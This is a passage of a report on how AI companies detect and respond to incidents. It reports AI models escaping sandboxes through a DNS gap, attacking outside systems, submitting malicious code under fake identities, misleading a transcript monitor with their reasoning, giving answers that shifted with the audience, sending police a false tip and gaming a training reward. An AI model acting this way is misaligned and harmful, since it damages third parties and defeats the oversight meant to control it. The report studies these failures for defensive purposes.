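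The best comparison group would be people who had no pause, but the US had none because the recommendation to pause was national. In Europe, some countries stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine in mid-March 2021, also over clots, while others continued. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared changes in vaccination between the two groups over 15 weeks. This design removes trends common to all the countries, but it cannot measure the full effect of the alarm on trust, because people in the countries that continued had read the same news.

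The varenicline warning seems to have done more lasting damage than the Janssen pause. It was a boxed warning for seven years, while the pause lasted ten days and ended with a public explanation. Americans who were wary of Janssen's vaccine could also choose one of two others. But the studies measured different things, prescriptions in one case and mostly attitudes in the other, so they can't establish that a short warning doesn't harm trust.

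### The FDA's signals from 2008 to 2019

In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, a study in *The BMJ*, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) examined all 603 potential safety signals that the FDA had publicly reported from its database of voluntary reports between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had reached a decision on 413 of them. It acted on 322 of those (78%), almost always by changing the drug's label. In 59 cases it also issued a public communication, such as a safety warning.

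An FDA decision to act does not prove that the drug caused the harm, so that 78% is not a positive predictive value. According to the researchers quoted by HCPLive, the agency needs little evidence to add a side effect to a label. The vaccine monitoring described earlier, where nine of ten alarms turned out to be false, used a stricter test because its staff checked for an actual increase in harm.

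The researchers then searched for outside evidence on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had settled 76 of them, and 57 of those had relevant published research. For 17 of the 57 (30%), at least one study supported the FDA's decision. Sentinel, the FDA's own system for studying insurance and health records, had published relevant assessments for four signals, and none of them supported the agency's action.

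The other 70% were not necessarily false alarms, because for many signals nobody had done a study that could have met the standard for support. *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022) explains that a study counted as support only if it found a statistically significant link in the same direction. Case reports, which made up 70% of the 1,712 publications, did not count.

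Studies of rare harms also need to be very large. Suppose a drug doubles a risk of 1 in 10,000. By the sample-size formula used earlier for complaint rates, a study would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 20,000 in each group, there would be about four cases on average among people taking the drug and two among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the day CDC suspended RotaShield, neither of its two hospital studies would have counted as support by this standard.

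A study counts as evidence against a signal only if it was large enough to have found the harm. The FDA's pooled trials of GLP-1 drugs come much closer to meeting that standard than a small study with an unclear result. The FDA also sees trial data and full case reports that outsiders do not, so it may have had good grounds for some decisions that look unsupported. But the public cannot check this. Schneider quotes the study's senior author, Joseph Ross, as saying that the agency should routinely publish the evidence behind each decision.

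### Lessons for AI incidents

The five famous cases don't show that early action is usually right. RotaShield is famous because a handful of reports turned out to matter, and Vioxx because millions of people took a dangerous drug for years. Historians would rarely write about a regulator who waited for better data and found nothing. The FDA's list of signals is less affected by this selection bias, but it doesn't record which dangers were real.

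The cases are better evidence of how decisions go wrong, and some of the same mistakes could easily happen at an AI company. The clearest is accepting an innocent explanation without checking whether it is large enough to account for the data. A protective effect of 14% could not explain a fivefold difference in heart attacks. A company's staff would make the same mistake if they attributed a tripling of complaints to a 20% rise in users, though they could catch it with a minute's arithmetic.

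AI faults differ in the same way as bowel obstructions and heart attacks. Users will quickly report a strange fault, like the stray Thai text in Claude's answers in 2025. They may never report that a model makes slightly more coding errors or gives slightly worse medical advice, because some coding errors and bad advice happen anyway. A company should therefore look for common harms by comparing model versions, even when few users complain.

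A company should also treat a temporary halt and a permanent withdrawal as separate decisions. The evidence available in July 1999 justified halting RotaShield, but confirming the danger did not show that the world was better off without the vaccine. Withdrawing a model may likewise take away something that many people used safely, or send them to a worse product.

The varenicline case shows the harm of leaving a precaution in place for years while waiting for a study that could settle the question. An AI company can often run a comparable study much faster, for example by putting thousands of saved prompts through the old and new versions of a model in a day. This works for faults that are visible in the model's answers. But if the worry is that a chatbot makes some users suicidal, the harm is rare, happens outside the conversation and may take months to appear. The company would then need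 nearly as much data as a drug regulator, and should plan for an investigation about as long.

The evidence about public trust applies least well to AI. People decide about a vaccine once or twice, on the advice of doctors and officials, while they use a chatbot every day and can see whether it seems to work. A company could measure a warning's effect by showing it to a random half of the affected users, provided the other half would not be in danger without it.

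AI companies could also copy the FDA's practice of publishing potential signals before it knows whether they are real. They could regularly publish a list of signals, with the eventual decision on each and the evidence for it. Because the list would include false alarms, researchers could use it to work out how often early action was justified.

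## Choosing a temporary measure and limiting its side effects

Once a company decides to act before it knows the cause, it has to choose a measure that limits the harm without causing too much harm itself. Measures with small side effects need less evidence, so a company can usually start with one of those and do more if the harm continues. Tech Policy Press (2024) published a list of options for released models, based on work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A company can block particular users, limit how often people query the model, switch off some of its features, restrict its use in critical infrastructure or, as a last resort, shut it down.

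### Comparing the measures

The table compares six measures for a model that runs on the company's own servers. The entries are rough guides, and a company that has never practiced a measure should expect it to take longer.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Reach | Reversibility | Evidence needed | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added warning | Minutes to hours | Users who read it | Easy to remove, but readers may go on believing it | One credible report | People ignore it, or avoid a product that is safe for them |
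| Changed system prompt | Hours | Everyone using that product | Easy | One confirmed example and a plausible guess at the cause | Worse answers on unrelated tasks |
| Usage limit | Hours | Mostly heavy users | Easy | Confirmed examples that share a condition, such as a long conversation | Cuts off legitimate long tasks |
| Feature switched off | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the feature | Easy for the company, slower for customers who rely on it | A confirmed fault in the feature, or one complete log if the harm is permanent | Loss of all the feature's good uses |
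| Rollback | About a day | Everyone on the new version | Fairly easy | Enough to pass the threshold, and reason to think the old version lacks the fault | Old faults return, and software built for the new version may break |
| Full pause | Seconds with a tested switch, otherwise hours | Everyone | Easy to lift, but lost time and customers may not come back | Credible evidence of severe harm that a narrower measure would not stop | Users lose the product and may move to a worse one |

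Changing the prompt works only if staff have guessed roughly what makes the model misbehave. The change also doesn't reach companies that build products on the model with their own prompts. Switching off a feature works whatever the cause, so it is the better choice when the harm is serious and nobody understands the fault.

A rollback requires a saved version from before the fault. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview, then unreleased. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic also changed the training environments before resuming, because the same training could have produced the same habits again.

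None of these measures can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can go on running it. Tech Policy Press describes a developer's ability to use its tools on such models as minimal or non-existent. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting services to drop the old one, but people who want the faulty version will keep it. A company that plans to release weights therefore has to address most of the risks before release.

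### Bing, Gemini and Grok

Microsoft limited Bing in February 2023, and Google limited Gemini in February 2024. Both companies have long since replaced the models, but the limits are still useful examples because we know how each one ended.

On February 15, Microsoft said that Bing chat sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into replies with the wrong tone. Two days later, it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. The limit suited the problem because the most alarming transcripts came from long conversations, and five was well below 15. Microsoft said most people found their answer within five questions and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

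Those figures understate the side effect because the people who held long conversations used Bing most. Many of them complained that Microsoft had ruined it. Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60 on February 21, then in steps to 30 and 300 by early June. Raising a limit gradually is an easy way to find out how much of it is still necessary. The cap did not prevent factual errors, because Bing could make them in its first answer.

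About three weeks after Gemini began generating images, users posted pictures it had made of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. On February 22, 2024, Google stopped the tool from generating images of people temporarily but left the rest of it running. The next day, Google gave two causes. It had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had become far more cautious than intended, refusing some harmless requests.

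The pause immediately stopped the offending pictures, but it also blocked every ordinary picture of a person. A few days later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks. Google began restoring it in late August, six months after the pause, with a new image model and for paying customers first. The long pause may have been justified, but users and businesses had planned for a much shorter one.

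xAI tried several measures within a day. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot Grok replied to users on the social network X with antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and said it was blocking hate speech before Grok could post it. It removed a line from Grok's published system prompt that told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. It also stopped Grok from replying in text on X.

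On July 12 xAI apologized and blamed an update to code that ran before the language model received a post. The update had been live for 16 hours and contained outdated instructions. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. xAI removed the outdated code and said the underlying model was not at fault.

If that account is right, deleting the line from the published prompt could not have solved the problem, because similar instructions were still reaching Grok from elsewhere. Switching off the replies worked without anyone knowing about those other instructions. The following week xAI had to change the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, because when asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". A company whose model can search the web should keep testing it after a scandal,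 since the news coverage can bring the behavior back.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work in 2026 after their models got into other organizations' computers. The pauses affected training and testing, not released products. During OpenAI's September pause, ChatGPT and the company's public service for developers ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

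Anthropic paused outside organizations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said it paused training to give itself time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run.

Before restarting its internal tests, Anthropic installed software that blocks escape attempts, searched recent transcripts and moved the riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes. The search found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling, but it did find wrong settings that models had used. Outside tests resumed under new rules. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers check this before every test. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. Finally,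 they confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a workaround.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By August 31 most training had resumed, but some environments were waiting for human review and others for a better version of the blocking software. Giving each part its own condition for restarting is sensible because low-risk work doesn't have to wait until the hardest problem is solved.

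Pausing outside testing cuts off independent evidence about the models in doubt. OpenAI faced a similar problem, because a general halt also stops safety research. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it was moving safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then checked the jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring used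 about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The second pause began a month later. On September 20, an agent in training was answering research questions with a stored copy of the web and was supposed to have no live internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

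OpenAI had described a rule for such cases in August. Staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it makes stopping the default and limits how long staff can debate the alert. If the September alert had that priority, the agent ran for about two hours longer than the rule allowed. A written rule is of little use if the switch for pausing the activity doesn't work, so companies should test the switch on live jobs.

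OpenAI says the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. The statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) suggests that the pause grew in two steps. The company stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the wider pause on September 25. It also chose to start a new run rather than continue training the model involved.

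OpenAI set conditions for restarting training but no date. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to run further attacks on its own defenses. It also expected to have to pause again as AI develops, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). To test its defenses, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organizations use, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

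Kahn (2026) reasonably concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements made after the summer's attack were insufficient, but they did have some value. OpenAI had needed a week or more to learn that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, while in September its monitor caught the agent in a quarter of an hour.

Outsiders had little way to check whether OpenAI had met its own conditions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reported in late October that neither had verified the fixes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argues that companies should have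 to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would give outsiders something definite to check.

#### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The central system that does this, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, covers all the company's research jobs that run models. It cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop their program. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the delay occurs because computers briefly store the permission to run before checking it again, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

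The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. If the monitor again took 15 minutes and staff used their full 30 minutes to examine the alert, a model would still have about 45 minutes before that order. A large job can also do a lot of work in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and in 35 seconds that many agents would do as much work as one agent does in 97 hours.

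If Control Room fails, model output in frontier research stops too. Stopping is the safer choice for research, where a false stop mostly wastes time and money. It would be harder to justify for a released model that a hospital relied on.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike showed how much damage a hurried protective measure can do. Its Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. When attackers adopt a new technique, CrowdStrike sends out a small file that describes what to look for. It released program updates in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind, but it sent these small files to every connected computer at once so that they would arrive quickly.

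The file that CrowdStrike sent on July 19 used 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble, which had made the company overconfident.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each one. It took about ten days to bring nearly all the computers back. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

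Afterwards CrowdStrike began sending these files out in stages too, starting with its own computers and a small group of others, and checking for crashes before each new stage. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files, fixed the checking software, and stopped the program from reading information that isn't there.

CrowdStrike's original reason for hurrying was fair, since customers are exposed until a file arrives, but a short trial adds little harm. The invented fault in the threshold example does 5 units of harm a day. Trying the fix on a few users for two hours delays everyone else's protection by two hours, which adds about 0.4 units of harm if the fault is real. If a broken fix would do 40 units of harm and the trial would reveal it, the trial is worthwhile whenever the chance of a broken fix is above about 1%. If there is only a 14% chance that the fault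 is real, the trial is worthwhile above 0.15%.

A small trial would have exposed the fault in CrowdStrike's file, because the file crashed almost every Windows computer that loaded it. Detecting rarer side effects takes a larger trial. If a new prompt spoils one conversation in 1,000, a trial has to cover about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled conversation, and someone then has to notice it.

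A bad chatbot prompt is easier to correct than a bad update to CrowdStrike's software, because the company can fix the prompt on its own servers, whatever state its customers' computers are in. This advantage shrinks with agents that work directly on customers' machines, because restoring the old prompt won't recover files the agent deleted.

### Starting and ending a measure

The coding agent that deleted a small business's accounting records and backups, in the earlier hypothetical case, makes a good example. The company doesn't yet know why it happened. It could take away the agent's ability to delete files, which is much less drastic than withdrawing the agent. Its record of the decision might fit on one page:

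- Trigger: one complete log in which the agent permanently deletes files that the user wanted to keep. The company agreed on this trigger before it released the agent.
- Authority: the manager on duty, or a named deputy, can order the measure without asking anyone else.
- Stages: staff accounts for half an hour, 1% of customers for an hour, then everyone.
- Logs: staff save the original conversation, the exact model version, the system prompt and the settings before changing anything.
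- Success: staff repeat the original request 300 times on copies of the folder, and no file disappears.
- Side effects: the share of coding tasks that the agent completes falls by no more than two percentage points.
- End: noon next Tuesday, unless the manager renews the measure in writing and gives a reason.

When a company hasn't decided beforehand what triggers a response or who can approve it, the first sign is a long gap between the alert and the action. Messages from those hours tend to show people agreeing that something is wrong while they look for someone with the authority to act. Two teams may also apply different measures at once, so nobody can tell which one helped.

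If a temporary measure goes to all users at once instead of in stages, its side effects usually show up within minutes as new complaints from everywhere. Staff can easily mistake these for the original fault getting worse and respond with more of the same measure. The difference is obvious when some users don't yet have the fix.

Even in a hurry, staff should save the evidence before restarting a server or updating a prompt, because either step can destroy logs that investigators will need to reproduce the fault. A company is right to remove harmful posts from public view, as xAI did, but it should keep private copies along with the instructions the model was following. For most faults, saving this evidence takes a few minutes. If the model is doing serious damage, staff should stop it first and then save whatever evidence is left.

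Without an agreed measure of success, people argue about whether the fix worked and often settle it by counting complaints. A usage limit that halves the number of conversations will roughly halve the complaints even if the model behaves exactly as before. A random sample of answers avoids this problem. Showing reliably that a fault has fallen from 4% of answers to 2% takes about 1,100 answers from before the change and 1,100 from after, by the sample-size formula used earlier. The company also has to sample harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything will pass any test for harmful answers alone. Google had to deal with both kinds of fault in Gemini.

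When a temporary measure has no end date, people can forget it or lose track of why it exists. For example, a temporary fix hid a compiler fault in Claude until Anthropic removed the fix in August 2025. An expiry date alone wouldn't have prevented that mistake. The record would also have needed to state the fix's purpose and include a test to run before removing it.

The date may arrive before anyone has decided whether to keep the measure, for example because someone is on vacation. If the measure lapses, a dangerous fault may return. If it stays, it may last for years, like the boxed warning on varenicline. A measure that guards against permanent harm, such as the ban on deleting files, is safer left in place, with the overdue decision sent to someone more senior every day until they make it. A limit on conversation length or a ban on a harmless kind of picture can lapse, preferably for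 1% of users first.

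## Investigating the cause and correcting the first account

A temporary measure gives investigators time, but a company often has to explain an incident in public before they finish. Anthropic did so in the summer of 2026, after several Claude models broke into outside organizations' computers. It published an explanation six days after finding the first cases and corrected it six weeks later. The break-ins all happened in pre-release cybersecurity tests, where the models ran without the safeguards of the public product.

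Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. In each one, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers, an exercise known as capture the flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest of the four incidents takes place, and nobody notices |
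| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts searching its own test records and stops all cybersecurity tests the same day |
| July 24 | Anthropic has found three incidents among 141,006 test runs |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| August 4 | The UK's AI Security Institute reports a separate incident from its own tests |
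| August 31 | Anthropic publishes an interim account |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes a full assessment, with a fourth incident and a changed diagnosis |

Anthropic began looking because a competitor had published an account of its own failure two days earlier, and it found all three cases in a day. None of the usual early signals contributed to the discovery. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

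### How the diagnosis changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not want. According to this account, somebody had set up the tests wrongly, and the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. The models' written reasoning seemed to support this, since much of it described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped when it recognized a real company.

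A month later Anthropic blamed the models as well as its own security. The September assessment describes two faults in the models, biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies what the model is already doing) and recklessness (continuing to try to finish a task even when that could do harm). Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

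The July account already contained reasons for doubt. Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful code in a public software library, after going to great lengths to register there. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. Anthropic noted in July that a human in the same position would probably have realized the library was real. Anthropic had the right facts but gave too much weight to the model's explanation of them.

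The first diagnosis also fitted the UK institute's case badly. The institute's testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a wrong setting could not explain why the model used fake identities to submit malicious code to a real project. Anthropic later judged that behavior severe too, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

The July diagnosis was still partly right. Anthropic continues to believe that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was the most clearly operational failure. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine.

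The July search had missed this incident because Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant records. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering records to give to METR. They ran the search of 481 million transcripts only after that. It also covered training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and it found the same four incidents.

Finding all four known cases is a weaker test of the scan than it may seem. A scan that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the scan also knew what those four cases looked like.

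### What the slower methods added

Anthropic's most useful method was to re-run a model from a chosen point in an incident. Researchers cut the saved transcript there, changed something the model had just seen, let it continue many times and counted how often it took each action. This let them test explanations that depend on what the model believed. For example, if a model attacks a system because it thinks the system is a simulation, it should stop when it sees evidence that the system is real.

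Such evidence made little difference to how often Mythos 5 went ahead. Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the harmful code. When signs that the internet was real were added, the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It abandoned its original route only when an added line stated outright that it had reached a live host on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

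Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It accessed the company's site in about 69% of unaltered re-runs, mostly to read pages or data. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit ban in the instructions cut it to zero. Clear limits on what Opus 4.7 may access would therefore help much more than better evidence that targets are real.

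The re-runs also removed most of the reassurance Anthropic had taken from the research model's behavior. When re-run from the moment it recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. In July, Anthropic had warned against reading much into single cases but still listed this one among its reasons for cautious optimism.

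When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every re-run within four turns of losing its target. This suggests an easy fix, since a working way to end the task would probably have prevented both that incident and the one with Opus 4.6.

Investigators can also interrupt a transcript to ask the model a question. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the code, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. The share fell to about 15% some 180 actions later and to nearly zero by the time the model published the code, even though evidence that the internet was real had been growing. Acknowledgments rose from 13% to 27% when researchers described the answer as a private note. This makes the answers hard to trust, because an honest report should not depend on who will read it. Researchers also found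 that general and pointed questions often drew different answers.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the output as real about 1% of the time. Part of that gap arose because the copies were asked whether the output was real, while the original reasoning often didn't address the question. But in 72% of cases, the original reasoning had described the output as simulated. The model could evidently recognize the evidence, but something about its task kept it from doing so during the incident.

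Anthropic also inspected the models' internal activity. One tool turns that activity into a written description, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. For 234 of Mythos 5's actions, its reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of those (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can be false, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often they are. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

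The re-runs have limits too. They begin partway through a transcript in which the model has already done things it should not have, and it may just continue. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Language models also graded most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This preference is strange after July, since both depend on the model's account of itself. The re-runs are better evidence of why the models acted as they did.

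#### The misled monitor

As described earlier, Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor that reads transcripts after the event. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that incident. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half of them.

However, hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake. The same monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. Its actions alone raised no alarm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alert, though this would cause more false alarms.

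Anthropic's newer monitors, which block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Since Anthropic built them after finding the first incidents, this is only modest evidence about how they would handle unfamiliar behavior.

#### The cause that remains uncertain

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning but identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks it. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the chosen version.

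It is also unclear how much newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The simulation cannot settle this disagreement because the newer models could recognize it as a test.

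### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. This also happened in an internal evaluation, in which the model had to invent and carry out small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for submitting tips about the murder.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned purchases, log-ins, new accounts, entering personal data and anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

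Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. The police system treated it as spam, and Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company disclosed it on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which models had exploited a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions on data. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

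None of the early-warning sources described so far was likely to catch this. The test had no user who could complain, and the police had no reason to suspect that a machine had written the tip. The instructions did not forbid using forms, so a monitor checking for forbidden actions could easily have missed this one.

The scan of 481 million transcripts may not have included this test, or Claude may have reviewed the transcript and judged it minor. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins and says their effects were minimal. So its September statement that it had found nothing else as severe could be true even though its logs contained a false murder tip. A reader could easily have taken the statement to mean there was nothing else to find.

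The effects were minimal partly by luck, because a detective who read the tip might have spent time on it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

A company running tests on real websites could list every form its models submit and have someone read the list, or a sample of it, each day. Nobody would need to guess in advance what might go wrong.

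### METR's investigation

The revised diagnosis is still Anthropic's account of its own models. In September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic has allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

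METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December 2026, about 12 weeks after the announcement. That may only mean the work is difficult. The earlier independent investigation of OpenAI's agents produced a report much faster, but its investigators spent six days on site and called their report brief.

Two other METR reviews from this autumn, neither about the incidents, show how much the terms of access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked other reviews.

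METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had better terms. METR saw extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential details, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on those details. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was evidently able to publish a disagreement with Anthropic, which is a good sign for the investigation still under way.

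### The case for publishing early

Anthropic's July account missed an incident and gave a misleading explanation of the others, but publishing it was probably still right. The affected organizations did not need it to learn of the incidents, since Anthropic had begun contacting them three days earlier. It mainly benefited other developers, just as OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 had led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days. If OpenAI had waited for a complete explanation, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open connection for weeks.

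Early publication also lets outsiders help. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, describes an online group whose members look for traces of AI agents on the public web. Apparently by early August, one member had correctly identified the package Mythos 5 had uploaded.

People can keep repeating a first explanation after it has been corrected. On July 30, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The September assessment cast doubt on what the models had believed. Yet The Next Web's article on that assessment, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still said that the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it".

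A company also has a motive to blame a setting instead of its product. This motive can affect the result even when everyone is honest, because people in a hurry tend to check a comfortable explanation less carefully. The published report of the rofecoxib trial likewise gave the explanation that favored the drug.

Most of the facts in the July account held up better than its explanation. On September 10, Anthropic corrected two details in its newer assessment. The harmful package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered only one neighboring system, not several. The July account had been closer on both points. A company can therefore publish what happened fairly early and leave the explanation open until it has tested one.

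### Wording a first statement

Anthropic's July account began with a promise to update it if any details changed. A general caution like this doesn't tell readers which sentences are doubtful, and further down the company stated flatly what Claude had believed. A first statement should separate what staff observed from what they infer and what they don't know, and give the date of the next update. With the facts Anthropic had in July, it might have read like this:

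| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Observed | In six of the 141,006 test runs we searched, a Claude model entered an outside organization's systems. Three organizations are affected. |
| Inferred | We think a wrong setting gave the models internet access. Their written reasoning often called these systems simulated, but we have not tested whether that explains the attacks. |
| Unknown | We do not know whether clear proof that the systems were real would have stopped the models. Our search may have missed some runs. |
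| Next update | We will publish again on August 14, even if we have nothing new to report. |

Writing that the model "called" the systems simulated, rather than that it "believed" they were simulated, would have avoided the most embarrassing part of the correction. It is also wise to leave out the word "isolated", because it implies that there are no undiscovered cases. Anthropic described three incidents as isolated in July, then found a fourth in August.

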